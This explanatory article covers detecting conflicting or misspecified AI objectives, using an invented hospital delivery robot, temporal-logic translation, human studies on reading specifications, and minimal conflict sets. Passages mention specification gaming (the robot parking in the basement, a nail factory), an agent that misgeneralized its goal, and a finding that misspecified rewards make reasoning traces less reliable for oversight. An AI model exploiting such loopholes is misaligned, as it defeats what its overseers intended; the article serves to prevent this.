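# Finding and repairing conflicting or wrongly specified AI objectives through explanations

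## What makes a set of objectives conflicting or wrong

An objective is anything that people tell an AI system to achieve, respect or maximise. It may be a goal ("the medicines are on the ward"), a rule ("never block a fire door"), a numerical score or an instruction in ordinary language. Objectives usually come in sets, and each item that people can keep, change or drop on its own is called a requirement. A set can have two kinds of fault before the system has done anything. The requirements may conflict, meaning that no behaviour available to the system satisfies all of them, or they may be misspecified, meaning that the system can satisfy them in a way their author did not want.

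Requirements engineers, who work out what software should do before anyone builds it, have long dealt with conflicting goals. So have researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program computes a sequence of actions to reach a goal. People who work on AI safety worry mostly about misspecification, a concern that *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) traces back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

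### An invented example: the hospital robot

In an invented example, a hospital delivery robot starts its round with 60 minutes of battery. It has five requirements from the staff, each with the number of battery minutes it uses and a value for how much the staff care about it.

| Requirement | Minutes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: deliver medicines | 30 | 5 |
| B: deliver linen | 25 | 4 |
| C: deliver meals | 20 | 2 |
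| D: collect samples | 10 | 3 |
| E: keep a reserve for emergency calls | 15 | 6 |

Together, the five requirements take 100 minutes, more than the battery allows, so they conflict. No single requirement causes the conflict, since the robot could meet any one of them with time to spare. Some smaller groups also exceed the battery's limit, and a program can find the source of the conflict by searching for the smallest such groups, called minimal conflict sets.

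If the staff give up linen and meals, the remaining objectives (medicines, samples and the reserve) take 55 minutes and no longer conflict. But if the staff wrote the reserve as "end the round with at least 15 minutes of charge", the robot could meet that requirement by finishing in the basement after the lifts have stopped for the night, with plenty of charge and no way to reach a patient. This set of objectives is consistent but wrong, and a program that looks only for conflicts would accept it.

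### Conflict is relative to a model

Whether requirements conflict depends on the actions and resources available to the system. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), a planning task lists the objects in the world, the available actions with their preconditions and effects, the initial state and the goals. Goals conflict when no sequence of the listed actions leads from the initial state to one where every goal holds. The paper gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both fall in the evening, so the parent can do only one of them. These two goals conflict because one parent can't do both at the same time, even though their wording is compatible. Adding a second adult to the model would remove the conflict.

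It follows that a wrong model can produce a false conflict. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense* (2025)

 describes such a case in household robotics: a solver, the program that searches for a plan, returned "unsolvable" for a task involving a microwave. The task was perfectly possible. Whoever wrote the list of actions had left out the one that starts the microwave. In the repair procedure of *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, a language model then examines the task description, proposes the missing action, and the solver tries again. If the language model finds no gap, the system accepts that the task is unsolvable and returns no plan.

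A wrong model can also hide a real conflict. If someone enters 120 minutes for the hospital robot's battery, a planner will find a round that meets all five requirements, but the robot will stop in a corridor after an hour. Hidden and false conflicts are quite different to debug. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, point out that an unsolvable model yields no plan to look at, while an incorrect or incomplete one yields wrong plans, which a person can at least inspect. They also note that a search for changes that make an unsolvable task solvable usually finds many, all equally good logically. Solvability is therefore weak evidence that a changed model is true. For example, the hospital robot's task would also become solvable if someone added a nonexistent charging point on the second floor to the model.

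Some conflicts appear only in certain circumstances. Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, use the standard example of a controller for a pump in a mine. One goal is that the pump goes off when there is methane, because switching it on could cause an explosion. Another is that the pump goes on when the water is high. The two are consistent, since the water may never rise, but when high water and methane occur together the controller must violate one of them. Requirements engineers call this divergence. Van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a survey of 2001, defines it through a boundary condition B. Goals G₁, …, Gₙ diverge, given the known properties Dom of the domain, if

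{B, G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ false,

which means that they contradict one another once B holds, and if leaving out any one goal restores consistency. B must also be more than a restatement that the goals fail. Plain contradiction is then a special case of divergence.

Robotics has a related distinction between unsatisfiable and unrealizable specifications. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, call a specification unsatisfiable if the robot cannot fulfil it in any environment, as when it must patrol rooms that no route connects. They call it unrealizable if some permitted environment can prevent success, for instance by closing a door. In one of their examples, a robot must reach the far end of a building but may not enter a certain region while it senses a person. If it always senses one, it can move among the first four rooms forever without breaking a safety rule or reaching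 the far end. The hospital robot's shortage of time makes its objectives unsatisfiable, because 100 minutes cannot fit into 60 in any environment.

### Misspecification

Mechergui and Sreedharan define misspecified goals in the same planning terms. G^H is the goal the human stated, and G* is everything the human really wants from the outcome. For a given robot and starting state, the stated goal is misaligned if some sequence of actions ends in a state that satisfies G^H but not G*. In their example, a user asks for a cup of tea and wants good tea, but the easiest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones left at the bottom of a cupboard. Mechergui and Sreedharan attribute much of the problem to users' mistaken beliefs about the robot, but a user can also misspecify a goal by forgetting something or overlooking a possibility.

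One bad plan is enough under this definition, even if the robot would never choose it. Like conflict, the definition is relative to a model. The same request would be harmless in a kitchen stocked only with good tea. When the stated requirements conflict, no plan satisfies them, good or bad, so poor wording can stay hidden until someone resolves the conflict. The hospital's reserve requirement was badly worded from the start, but finishing in the basement became possible only after linen and meals were removed.

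A single bad plan proves the fault, so a planner can search for one. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) sets the planner's goal to a state that should never occur. If the planner finds a way to reach that state, the task has a flaw, and the method changes as few actions as possible to make the goal unsolvable. This depends on someone having thought of the bad state, and nobody had in the basement case.

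### Hard goals, soft goals and rewards

When requirements conflict, people have to give something up, and it helps if they have marked in advance what that may be. A hard goal is one that the system must meet. A soft goal is one that people want but may give up. In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020),

 a planning task has separate entries for hard goals, soft goals and a budget, which for the hospital robot would be the 60 minutes. The tasks in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* belong to what planners call oversubscription planning. As *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) puts the problem, the plan must satisfy all the hard goals and a maximal subset of the soft ones, meaning a subset to which the planner can add nothing more. There may be several. If the emergency reserve is the robot's only hard goal, 45 minutes remain,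 and four combinations are maximal: medicines with samples, linen with meals, linen with samples, and meals with samples. The planner has no grounds for preferring one of these until someone supplies a preference.

Requirements engineers also use "soft goal" to mean a goal whose satisfaction nobody can clearly establish, such as "serve more passengers", as van Lamsweerde explains. A soft goal in the planning sense can be precise, such as delivering linen.

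A reward function expresses preferences as numbers by assigning a score to each state or action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers either write this function by hand or train a neural network to predict how a person would rate a given behaviour. The AI system then learns to act in ways that maximise its expected total future reward.

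Conflicts are harder to see in a reward function. Suppose the staff turn the values in the table into one. The planner no longer returns "unsolvable", because some combination that fits the battery always has the highest total. The robot carries out that combination, and no error message appears for the deliveries it leaves out. The values also imply judgements that whoever chose them may never have made, for example that linen and meals together are worth 4 + 2 = 6, as much as the reserve for emergencies.

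If a planner only reports that a task is unsolvable, or leaves out an objective without saying so, people have little to act on. Fouilhé and colleagues treat an explanation as one party's answer to another's question. When no plan exists, people ask why not, or how they could make the task solvable. When a plan exists but leaves something out, they ask why, whether the planner could still fit it in, and what they would have to give up. In the family example, a parent whose plan already includes the match asks how to find time to cook dinner, and the answer is to cancel the match.

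### Why check before optimising

A weak optimiser may meet a badly worded goal in the intended way by luck, but a strong one is more likely to find an unintended way if it scores better. The hospital robot might end up in the basement once by accident, but if parking there saves two minutes, a good planner will park it there every night.

Bengio and colleagues make the general argument with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Optimising a practical approximation of what people want improves the real outcome at first, but past some point it makes the outcome worse while the score keeps rising. They illustrate this with an admittedly apocryphal nail factory, which met a quota for the number of nails by making masses of tiny useless ones and a quota for weight by making a few huge ones. The argument does not establish where the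 turning point lies for any particular system, but it is a reason to look for loopholes before adding optimising power, since added power makes each loophole more likely to matter.

Late discovery is also expensive. Carvalho and colleagues say that defects caused by misunderstanding what software should do are among the costliest to fix, and van Lamsweerde (2001), citing Boehm's 1981 work, reports that correcting requirements errors late is extremely expensive. This evidence concerns older, conventional software. It probably carries over to trained systems, where correcting the objective can mean repeating the training, but these sources do not measure that. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) reports that training on a misspecified reward also makes a model's written reasoning a less reliable sign of what the model is doing, which makes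 oversight harder.

Even after an early check, people may still need to revise their objectives once the optimiser has run. Fouilhé and colleagues describe planning as a process that begins before the goals are fully defined, and people often discover what they want by seeing a plan they dislike. Bengio and colleagues add that a foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, which nobody can do. An early check therefore reduces the number of faults that reach the optimiser but cannot certify that none are left.

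### A correct goal, wrongly learned

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, and no check of the specification can catch this. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues retell, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The reward was correct because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The goal it had learned matched the intended one throughout training but diverged from it once the coin was moved.

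This is called goal misgeneralization. The fault is in what the agent learned, so someone could read the coin reward line by line, prove it consistent and search it for loopholes without finding anything wrong. The remedy has to involve testing the trained system in situations that differ from its training. A planner that searches directly for actions meeting a written goal does not have this problem, because it has no separately learned goal that could differ from the written one. A trained system can have both a wrong reward and a learned goal that differs from that reward.

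### The order of the work

To find and repair faults in the specification itself, people first write the objectives precisely enough for a program to examine. The program checks whether all the requirements can be met at once, given a model of the situation, which people should also check. If the requirements conflict, the program explains which ones clash and answers questions about the alternatives. People then choose whether to drop a requirement, weaken one, or correct the model. Finally, they test whether the resulting consistent set is what they meant. If it is not, they revise the written objectives and repeat the process.

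## Writing objectives down and checking that they say what was meant

People can write an objective in several forms, and the form affects what a program can check. The simplest is a list of goals, which a planner treats as facts that must hold when the plan ends, such as medicines being on the ward and samples being in the laboratory. Such a list cannot express that the medicines should arrive before the linen, or that the robot must never block a fire door. Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about order and time, can express both. A reward function can express how much one outcome matters compared with another. Plain language can express nearly anything, including wishes such as "be considerate to visitors", but a planner cannot use it until someone translates it.

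| Form | What it can express | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| List of goals | Facts that should hold at the end | Whether one plan can achieve them all |
| Temporal-logic formula | Order, repetition, prohibitions and, in some versions, deadlines | Whether any behaviour satisfies the formula, and whether a given behaviour does |
| Weighted reward | How much each outcome is worth | The score of a given behaviour and, in small problems, the best possible score |
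| Plain language | Almost anything, including vague wishes | Very little until someone translates it |

People can also combine these forms. In the planning tool of Fouilhé and colleagues, the list of goals may include temporal formulas, so the request "never bring kids shopping" becomes □¬at(kid, store), where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". This combination suits the search for conflicts because the formulas can express order and prohibition, and because each requirement stays separate, so a program can remove one and test the rest. A reward function merges the requirements into a single total, so people need other ways to see what it would make the system do.

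However, few people can read temporal logic. Fouilhé and colleagues consider it unsuitable as an input language for lay users and put a translator between the user and the planner. But the translator can introduce new mistakes.

### From a sentence to a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the most widely used version, treats a behaviour as a sequence of moments, called a trace. At each moment, each simple statement, such as "the robot is on the ward", is either true or false. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) uses four operators to connect the moments.

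| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x holds now and at every later moment ("always") |
| F(x) | x holds now or at some later moment ("eventually") |
| X(x) | x holds at the next moment |
| x U y | y holds at some moment, and x holds at every moment before that ("until") |

Formulas also contain "not" (!), "and" (&) and "if … then" (->). A behaviour satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first moment.

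Suppose the hospital staff write: "If there is an emergency call, the robot goes to the ward." It is easiest to build the formula from the inside. The robot need not be on the ward already, so the second half becomes F(ward). Adding the condition gives call -> F(ward). The staff mean every call, whenever it comes, so the whole formula needs an "always" around it:

G(call -> F(ward))

The English sentence has no word for "always", so a translator can easily leave out the G. Without it, the formula applies only to the moment the robot sets off. If nobody calls at that moment, the robot has satisfied the formula and may ignore every later call. Even the correct version sets no deadline. Signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL, adds measured quantities and time limits, so F[0,5](ward) means "on the ward within five minutes".

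The second requirement is: "Keep the medicine drawer locked until the robot reaches the ward." It becomes

locked U ward

The robot must reach the ward at some point, and the drawer must be locked at every moment before that. The formula doesn't restrict the drawer afterwards, so it could stay locked in front of the nurse. Someone who wanted to stress the locking might write G(locked) U ward instead. Unless the robot starts on the ward, that formula keeps the drawer locked forever. If another requirement is that the nurse takes the medicines out, a program would report a conflict introduced by the translation.

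An accurate translation does not improve a badly worded objective. The staff's reserve requirement, "end the round with at least 15 minutes of charge", becomes G(end -> charge15), which matches their words exactly, but the robot in the basement still satisfies the formula.

### Translation by language models

Older translators relied on grammatical rules and sentence templates, so users had to write their requirements to fit them. A language model accepts ordinary sentences. The usual prompt contains the requirement, the permitted operators and perhaps a few worked examples, and the model returns a formula.

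In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents into linear temporal logic. Each model translated each requirement five times, in separate sessions, which gave 450 formulas to check by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Depending on the model, at least one of the five attempts was correct for 87% to 93% of the requirements. But someone then has to recognise a correct attempt, and Newcomb and Ochoa point out that this person would probably need to know some temporal logic.

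Accuracy was lower on a larger and harder test. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) randomly generated 897 different formulas and added 578 rewritten versions with the same meaning, for a total of 1,475. They turned these into English by fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the results. A program then checked whether each translation back into logic was equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, translating 68% correctly without examples in the prompt and 69% with them. GPT-5.5 scored 63% and 67%, a few points better than GPT-5.4. When the formulas described a robot moving between coloured regions, and the model also had to match words to places, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 48% of the time.

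These numbers depend heavily on the test. Random formulas can be far more complicated than any a hospital would need, and some of the English paraphrases were faulty. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had failed on and rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases in the set, which raised the average score by about ten points. They also cite a 2025 benchmark, VLTL, that reported higher accuracies, 95% to 100%, but contained only 43 formulas. Their five models scored between 62% and 76% on its requirements, a gap that may come from differences in prompting or scoring.

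Translation accuracy depended more on the complexity of a sentence's meaning than on its length. Bayat and colleagues measured complexity partly by the size of the smallest automaton (a simple state machine) that accepts exactly the behaviours the formula allows. With the other measures held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in this size cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half (a coefficient of −0.815, and e^−0.815 ≈ 0.44). Sentence length had a significant effect for only one of the five models. A short sentence with an awkward exception can therefore be harder to translate than a long list of conditions.

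The errors that Newcomb and Ochoa counted fit this. Thirty-two formulas left out part of the requirement, 29 contained a badly defined basic statement, and 23 could be true for behaviour that the requirement forbids. Only two had incorrect syntax. The models did worst on a requirement that allowed manual override except under two special conditions, and 17% of their formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong answer had the form "if neither condition holds, override is permitted". When either condition holds, the "if" part is false, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false "if" part is true. The formula therefore places no restriction on override in the cases where the requirement forbids it.

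For the hospital robot, the same mistake would turn "the robot may use the public lift except during a fire alarm" into G(!alarm -> lift). That formula requires the robot to be in the lift whenever there is no alarm and allows it to be there during one. The correct formula is G(lift -> !alarm), which means that whenever the robot is in the lift, there is no alarm.

Another fault is that some models defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as two separate basic statements instead of defining one as the negation of the other. A planner that treats the two as independent may let both be true at once, which can hide a real conflict.

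Automatic checks catch few of these errors. In the tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a translation system that forces its output to follow the grammar of LTL, 86.2% of the formulas were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true. Only 27.8% meant the same as the requirement, so at least 58% passed every automatic check but were wrong. The older general-purpose models in that comparison, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse, with at most 15.4% correct. Some requirements have no correct translation. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports one benchmark item, "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", that was unintelligible even when read alongside the official answer.

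A program cannot check a translation against what the author meant, so most systems ask the user to confirm it. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to turn the formula back into English, and they build a controller only after the user approves. Newcomb and Ochoa describe nl2spec, a 2023 tool in which the model lists which phrase produced which part of the formula, so that a user can correct one phrase without rewriting the rest. Approval matters a great deal because the later steps reliably follow the formula. Bayat and colleagues obtained a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements that their software could handle, and every controller met its formula. They left the question of how well users catch a wrong translation for future work.

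### Can people check a specification by reading it?

Researchers in formal methods, the field that specifies and verifies systems mathematically, have often claimed that people can interpret temporal logic. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Twenty-two cited no research on human understanding to support it, and none of the 25 had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

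They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a grid on which a blue team had to capture a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red players. Next to the grid was an STL specification that limited how the blue team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because some plan could satisfy it and still lose. The last answer describes a misspecified objective. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for each correct judgement.

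Participants' average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan, and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan, although a single winning plan is little evidence that a specification is valid. This is the worst direction for a bias when checking an AI system's objectives, because it leads people to approve faulty specifications.

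Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were slightly more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. They scored somewhat better than the others, though with wide variation, so a confident expert's approval is still weak evidence that a specification is correct.

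Changing the format of the specifications did not significantly affect accuracy either. Participants saw some as raw formulas, some as English text with one condition per line, and some as decision trees, and they preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the whole problem, which matters for systems that show users an English back-translation. Participants could read each condition but had difficulty working out everything that the conditions together would allow.

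The setting was artificial. Most participants were new to both the logic and the game, whereas a nurse checking rules for a hospital robot would at least know the hospital. On the other hand, the specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols), and "winning" is a much clearer intention than most people have for a robot.

### Common misreadings

Greenman and colleagues used smaller tasks to study the mistakes people make with the LTL operators themselves. After a first round to collect likely mistakes, they tested 57 students taking a logic course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and later 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula.

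Writing formulas was much harder than reading them. Both groups of students got 47% of the English-to-LTL translations wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. For LTL-to-English translations, the error rates were 23% and 24% for the two student groups and 15% for the researchers.

The most common writing error was leaving out "always", as in the emergency-call example. Every group made this error at least once on every question. Readers had more trouble with "until". Many thought that x U y is satisfied if x continues forever and y never happens, so they would accept a robot that keeps the medicine drawer locked but never reaches the ward. Others thought that x must stop once y begins, so they would expect the drawer to unlock on arrival, which the formula does not require.

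Several researchers also made a subtler mistake. The task was to write "the red light is on in exactly one state", and a popular answer was F(red & X(G(!red))), which means that the light is on at some moment and stays off from the next moment onward. This formula also allows the light to turn on and off any number of times beforehand, because F ("eventually") can refer to the last time the light is on instead of the first. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

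Some wrong answers came from the wording of the questions. Participants took "Blue will turn on" to imply that the light is off now, but the researchers meant only that it is on now or later. When the researchers reworded the questions, these errors nearly disappeared. The participants had no software to test their formulas, so error rates in practice may be lower. But software does not remove the problem, because it tests a system against the formula as written, and a system built on the same misunderstanding will pass.

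### Working through behaviours instead

If the difficulty lies in imagining what a specification allows, making people work through examples might help. Siu's group tested this in a second experiment, reported in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). They gave 55 adults a similar game with ten specifications each and two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group answered directly. The other two groups had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the specification before they could answer "valid", or one losing route before they could answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program also checked that each route satisfied the specification.

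| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. With roughly 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but it rules out a large one. All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, though these scores are not comparable with the earlier 45%, which came from three options. The exercise did increase the time people spent on the task. Feedback also seemed to reduce frustration, since only one of the 14 participants who reported confusion or frustration was in the group that received feedback.

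The task itself may be part of the reason. A specification that allows one losing route usually also allows many winning ones, and a person who draws three winning routes has met the condition for answering "valid" without finding the losing one. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that satisfied it. One participant used a better method, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught and asking whether the specification would stop it.

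A program can do that kind of searching by looking for a behaviour that satisfies one candidate formula and violates the other, then asking the user whether that behaviour is acceptable. To tell G(call -> F(ward)) from the version without G, it could show a robot that receives a call ten minutes into its round and carries on to the linen store. The staff would object at once, without reading either formula. Examples can also expose faults that a back-translation cannot. If a system translates the reserve formula back into English, the staff will see their own sentence and approve it, but a picture of the robot stranded in the basement shows them what they forgot to specify.

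Some indirect evidence suggests that single behaviours are easier to judge. In Greenman and colleagues' largest group, about one in eight of the students' judgements about whether a trace satisfied a formula showed a misreading (64 of 513), while nearly half of the formulas they wrote contained errors. However, the students still had to read the formula to judge the trace. Siu and colleagues reanalysed this data and found signs of affirmation bias there too, in which people have more trouble recognising a trace that breaks a formula than one that satisfies it.

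There is little direct evidence. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes an STL Debugger that generates example behaviours for a formula, so the user can check whether it says what they meant, revise it, and check again. Its authors found the tool useful for writing their own traffic formulas, even though they were trained in logic, but they were reporting their own experience, not a user study. *CEDAR* (2026) learns the specification from a person's corrections. It needed four to eight counterexamples to learn each rule in the video game Minecraft, such as "mining only at night". One author supplied all the counterexamples, so the experiment does not show how well other people would do. A mistaken counterexample can also teach the system the wrong rule.

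The choice of examples also matters, because a specification may allow far more behaviours than anyone could review. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing behaviours that only just satisfy the specification. STL makes these easy to find because it can score how close each behaviour comes to a violation. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is, so that "yes" is no longer the easy answer. Neither group has reported testing its suggestion. Showing only borderline behaviours would also miss the hospital robot that ends its round in the basement with 40 minutes of charge, because it satisfies the reserve requirement comfortably.

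## Finding the smallest sets of requirements that conflict

A program can find out why the hospital robot cannot meet all five requirements by checking parts of the list separately. The checks identify the smallest groups of requirements that conflict and the smallest groups that the staff could drop so that the robot can meet the rest.

### Definitions

Let R be the full set of requirements. A subset of R is achievable if, given the model of the situation, at least one available behaviour satisfies everything in it. Fouilhé and colleagues define both kinds of group for planning goals, and the definitions carry over to other requirements:

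- U ⊆ R is a minimal conflict set if U is not achievable but every proper subset of U is.
- M ⊆ R is a minimal correction set if removing M from R leaves an achievable set, and removing only part of M does not.

Papers usually abbreviate these as MUS (minimal unsatisfiable or unsolvable subset) and MCS.

The methods below all depend on monotonicity, which means that adding a requirement can rule out behaviours but never allow new ones. Every subset of an achievable set is therefore achievable, and every set that contains a conflict also conflicts. To confirm that a conflict is minimal, a program only has to remove each requirement in turn and check that the rest are achievable together, because every smaller subset is contained in one of the sets it has tested.

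For the hospital robot, a set of requirements is achievable if its minutes add up to 60 or less. We write ABC for the set that contains A, B and C. The example has five minimal conflict sets.

| Minimal conflict set | Requirements | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | medicines, linen, meals | 75 |
| ABD | medicines, linen, samples | 65 |
| ABE | medicines, linen, reserve | 70 |
| ACE | medicines, meals, reserve | 65 |
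| BCDE | linen, meals, samples, reserve | 70 |

A conflicting set is minimal if no member is redundant, even if smaller conflicting sets exist. BCDE is minimal because the robot has time for any three of its four members. ABCD is not, because A, B and C conflict without D. All four of the three-member conflicts include the medicines, so someone who saw only those might cancel the medicines and expect the problem to go away. But the robot would still have 70 minutes of work and too little time for it, because B, C, D and E also conflict.

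There are seven minimal correction sets.

| Minimal correction set | What the robot can still do | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AB | meals, samples, reserve | 45 |
| AC | linen, samples, reserve | 50 |
| AD | linen, meals, reserve | 60 |
| AE | linen, meals, samples | 55 |
| BC | medicines, samples, reserve | 55 |
| BE | medicines, meals, samples | 60 |
| CDE | medicines, linen | 55 |

CDE is a minimal conflicting set even though the other six have only two members each. Medicines and linen take 55 minutes, so adding back even the ten-minute sample collection would exceed the limit. The table doesn't rank the corrections because the ranking depends on the value the staff would lose under each.

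### How conflicts and corrections determine each other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflict sets.

To see why, suppose the staff remove a set H. If H shares no member with some minimal conflict, that whole conflict remains, so the remaining requirements are not achievable. Conversely, if the remaining requirements are not achievable, discarding them one at a time for as long as the rest still conflict produces a minimal conflict. It contains no member of H, since those were already removed. Removing H therefore makes the remaining requirements achievable exactly when H contains at least one member of every minimal conflict, and the smallest such sets are the minimal hitting sets.

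For example, BE hits all five conflicts, because B is in ABC, ABD, ABE and BCDE, and E is in ACE. Neither B nor E is enough alone, because B is not in ACE, and E is not in ABC or ABD.

Conversely, the minimal conflict sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets. If a set U shares no member with some correction set M, then U is achievable, because it lies within the requirements left after removing M, and those are achievable together. If U is achievable, then removing everything outside U restores consistency, so the removed requirements include a minimal correction set that shares no member with U. A set therefore conflicts exactly when it hits every minimal correction set. Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery*, state the relation in both directions and use it to repair contradictory results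 from statistical tests.

The first direction comes from work on diagnosing faulty machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, assumed that every component of a device works and compared the behaviour this predicts with the observed behaviour. If the two differ, some of those assumptions must be false. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observation. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

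His example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it returned two wrong outputs. The three diagnoses are gate X₁ alone, X₂ with O₁, and X₂ with A₂. The minimal hitting sets of these diagnoses are the conflicts, {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, A₂, O₁}. An engineer who knew only the possible repairs could work out which groups of gates cannot all be working correctly.

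### Finding one conflict by deletion

The simplest way to find a minimal conflict is deletion filtering. The program starts with the whole list and tries leaving out one requirement at a time. If the remaining requirements still conflict, it discards that requirement for good; otherwise, it puts it back. After one pass through the list, a minimal conflict set remains.

The result depends on the order in which the program tries the requirements.

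| Step | Trying A to E | Trying E to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BCDE takes 70 minutes: discard A | ABCD takes 85 minutes: discard E |
| 2 | CDE takes 45 minutes: keep B | ABC takes 75 minutes: discard D |
| 3 | BDE takes 50 minutes: keep C | AB takes 55 minutes: keep C |
| 4 | BCE takes 60 minutes: keep D | AC takes 50 minutes: keep B |
| 5 | BCD takes 55 minutes: keep E | BC takes 45 minutes: keep A |
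| Result | BCDE | ABC |

One pass is enough because any subset of an achievable set of requirements is also achievable (monotonicity). If leaving out a requirement makes the current set achievable, leaving it out of any later, smaller set will too, so the program never has to reconsider that requirement.

Both results are correct, but they would give the staff different impressions. BCDE omits the medicines, and ABC omits the samples and the reserve. Someone who saw only BCDE might cancel the sample collection, which would resolve that conflict but still leave the robot with 90 minutes of work. A message that presents one conflict as the reason for the failure is therefore misleading when there are others, and which conflict it presents may depend only on how someone typed the list.

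A program can also choose the order to produce any particular minimal conflict, by first trying to remove every requirement outside it. For example, trying to remove B and D first leaves ACE.

### QuickXplain

Deletion filtering needs a check for every requirement, even if only two in a list of a thousand clash. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, can discard many requirements with a single check. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, gives a general version that works for any monotone property. In terms of requirements, it looks like this:

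```
QuickXplain(requirements, background):
    if background + requirements is achievable:
        return "no conflict"
    if requirements is empty:
        return nothing
    return Search(background, requirements, background)

Search(added, candidates, background):
    if added is not empty and background is not achievable:
        return nothing
    if candidates has one member:
        return candidates
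    split candidates into a first half F and a second half S
    S' = Search(F, S, background + F)
    F' = Search(S', F, background + S')
    return F' + S'
```

The background contains what the program assumes while it searches. "Added" is the part that was just added to the background. If "Added" is empty, the program skips the check because it already has the result.

Each call to Search first checks whether the background conflicts by itself. If it does, no candidates are needed and the program discards them all. Otherwise, it splits the candidates in half. It finds which members of the second half are needed when the whole first half is added to the background, then which members of the first half are needed when only the members kept from the second half are added.

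For the hospital list in the order A to E, the program first confirms that all five conflict. It then checks ABC, which takes 75 minutes and still conflicts, so this one check eliminates both D and E. AB takes 55 minutes and does not conflict, so C is necessary. C alone takes 20 minutes, so at least one of A and B is also necessary. AC takes 50 minutes, so B is necessary, and BC takes 45, so A is too. The program returns ABC after six checks.

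Deletion filtering also uses six checks if it begins by checking the whole list. With the list reversed, QuickXplain needs eight and returns BCDE, so it saves no checks on a problem this small. QuickXplain tends to keep requirements near the front of the list, while deletion filtering tends to discard those it tries first.

The method needs far fewer checks than deletion filtering when the list is long and the conflict is small. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the number of checks as O(k log n) for a conflict of k members in a list of n. Finding three conflicting requirements among a thousand would therefore take tens of checks, compared with a thousand for deletion filtering.

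Many people find it hard to see why the two halves combine into a set with no redundant members. Rodler reports that even professors who specialise in algorithms needed to write out every step of an example, and that nobody had published a proof of the original algorithm, although the paper had 420 citations by January 2020. Suppose some member s of S′ were redundant in the final answer, so that F′ and the rest of S′ still conflict. F contains F′, so F and the rest of S′ would conflict as well. But the program chose S′ so that every member is necessary even when all of F is present, so s cannot be redundant. No member of F′ can be redundant either, because the program chose F′ with S′ already in the background.

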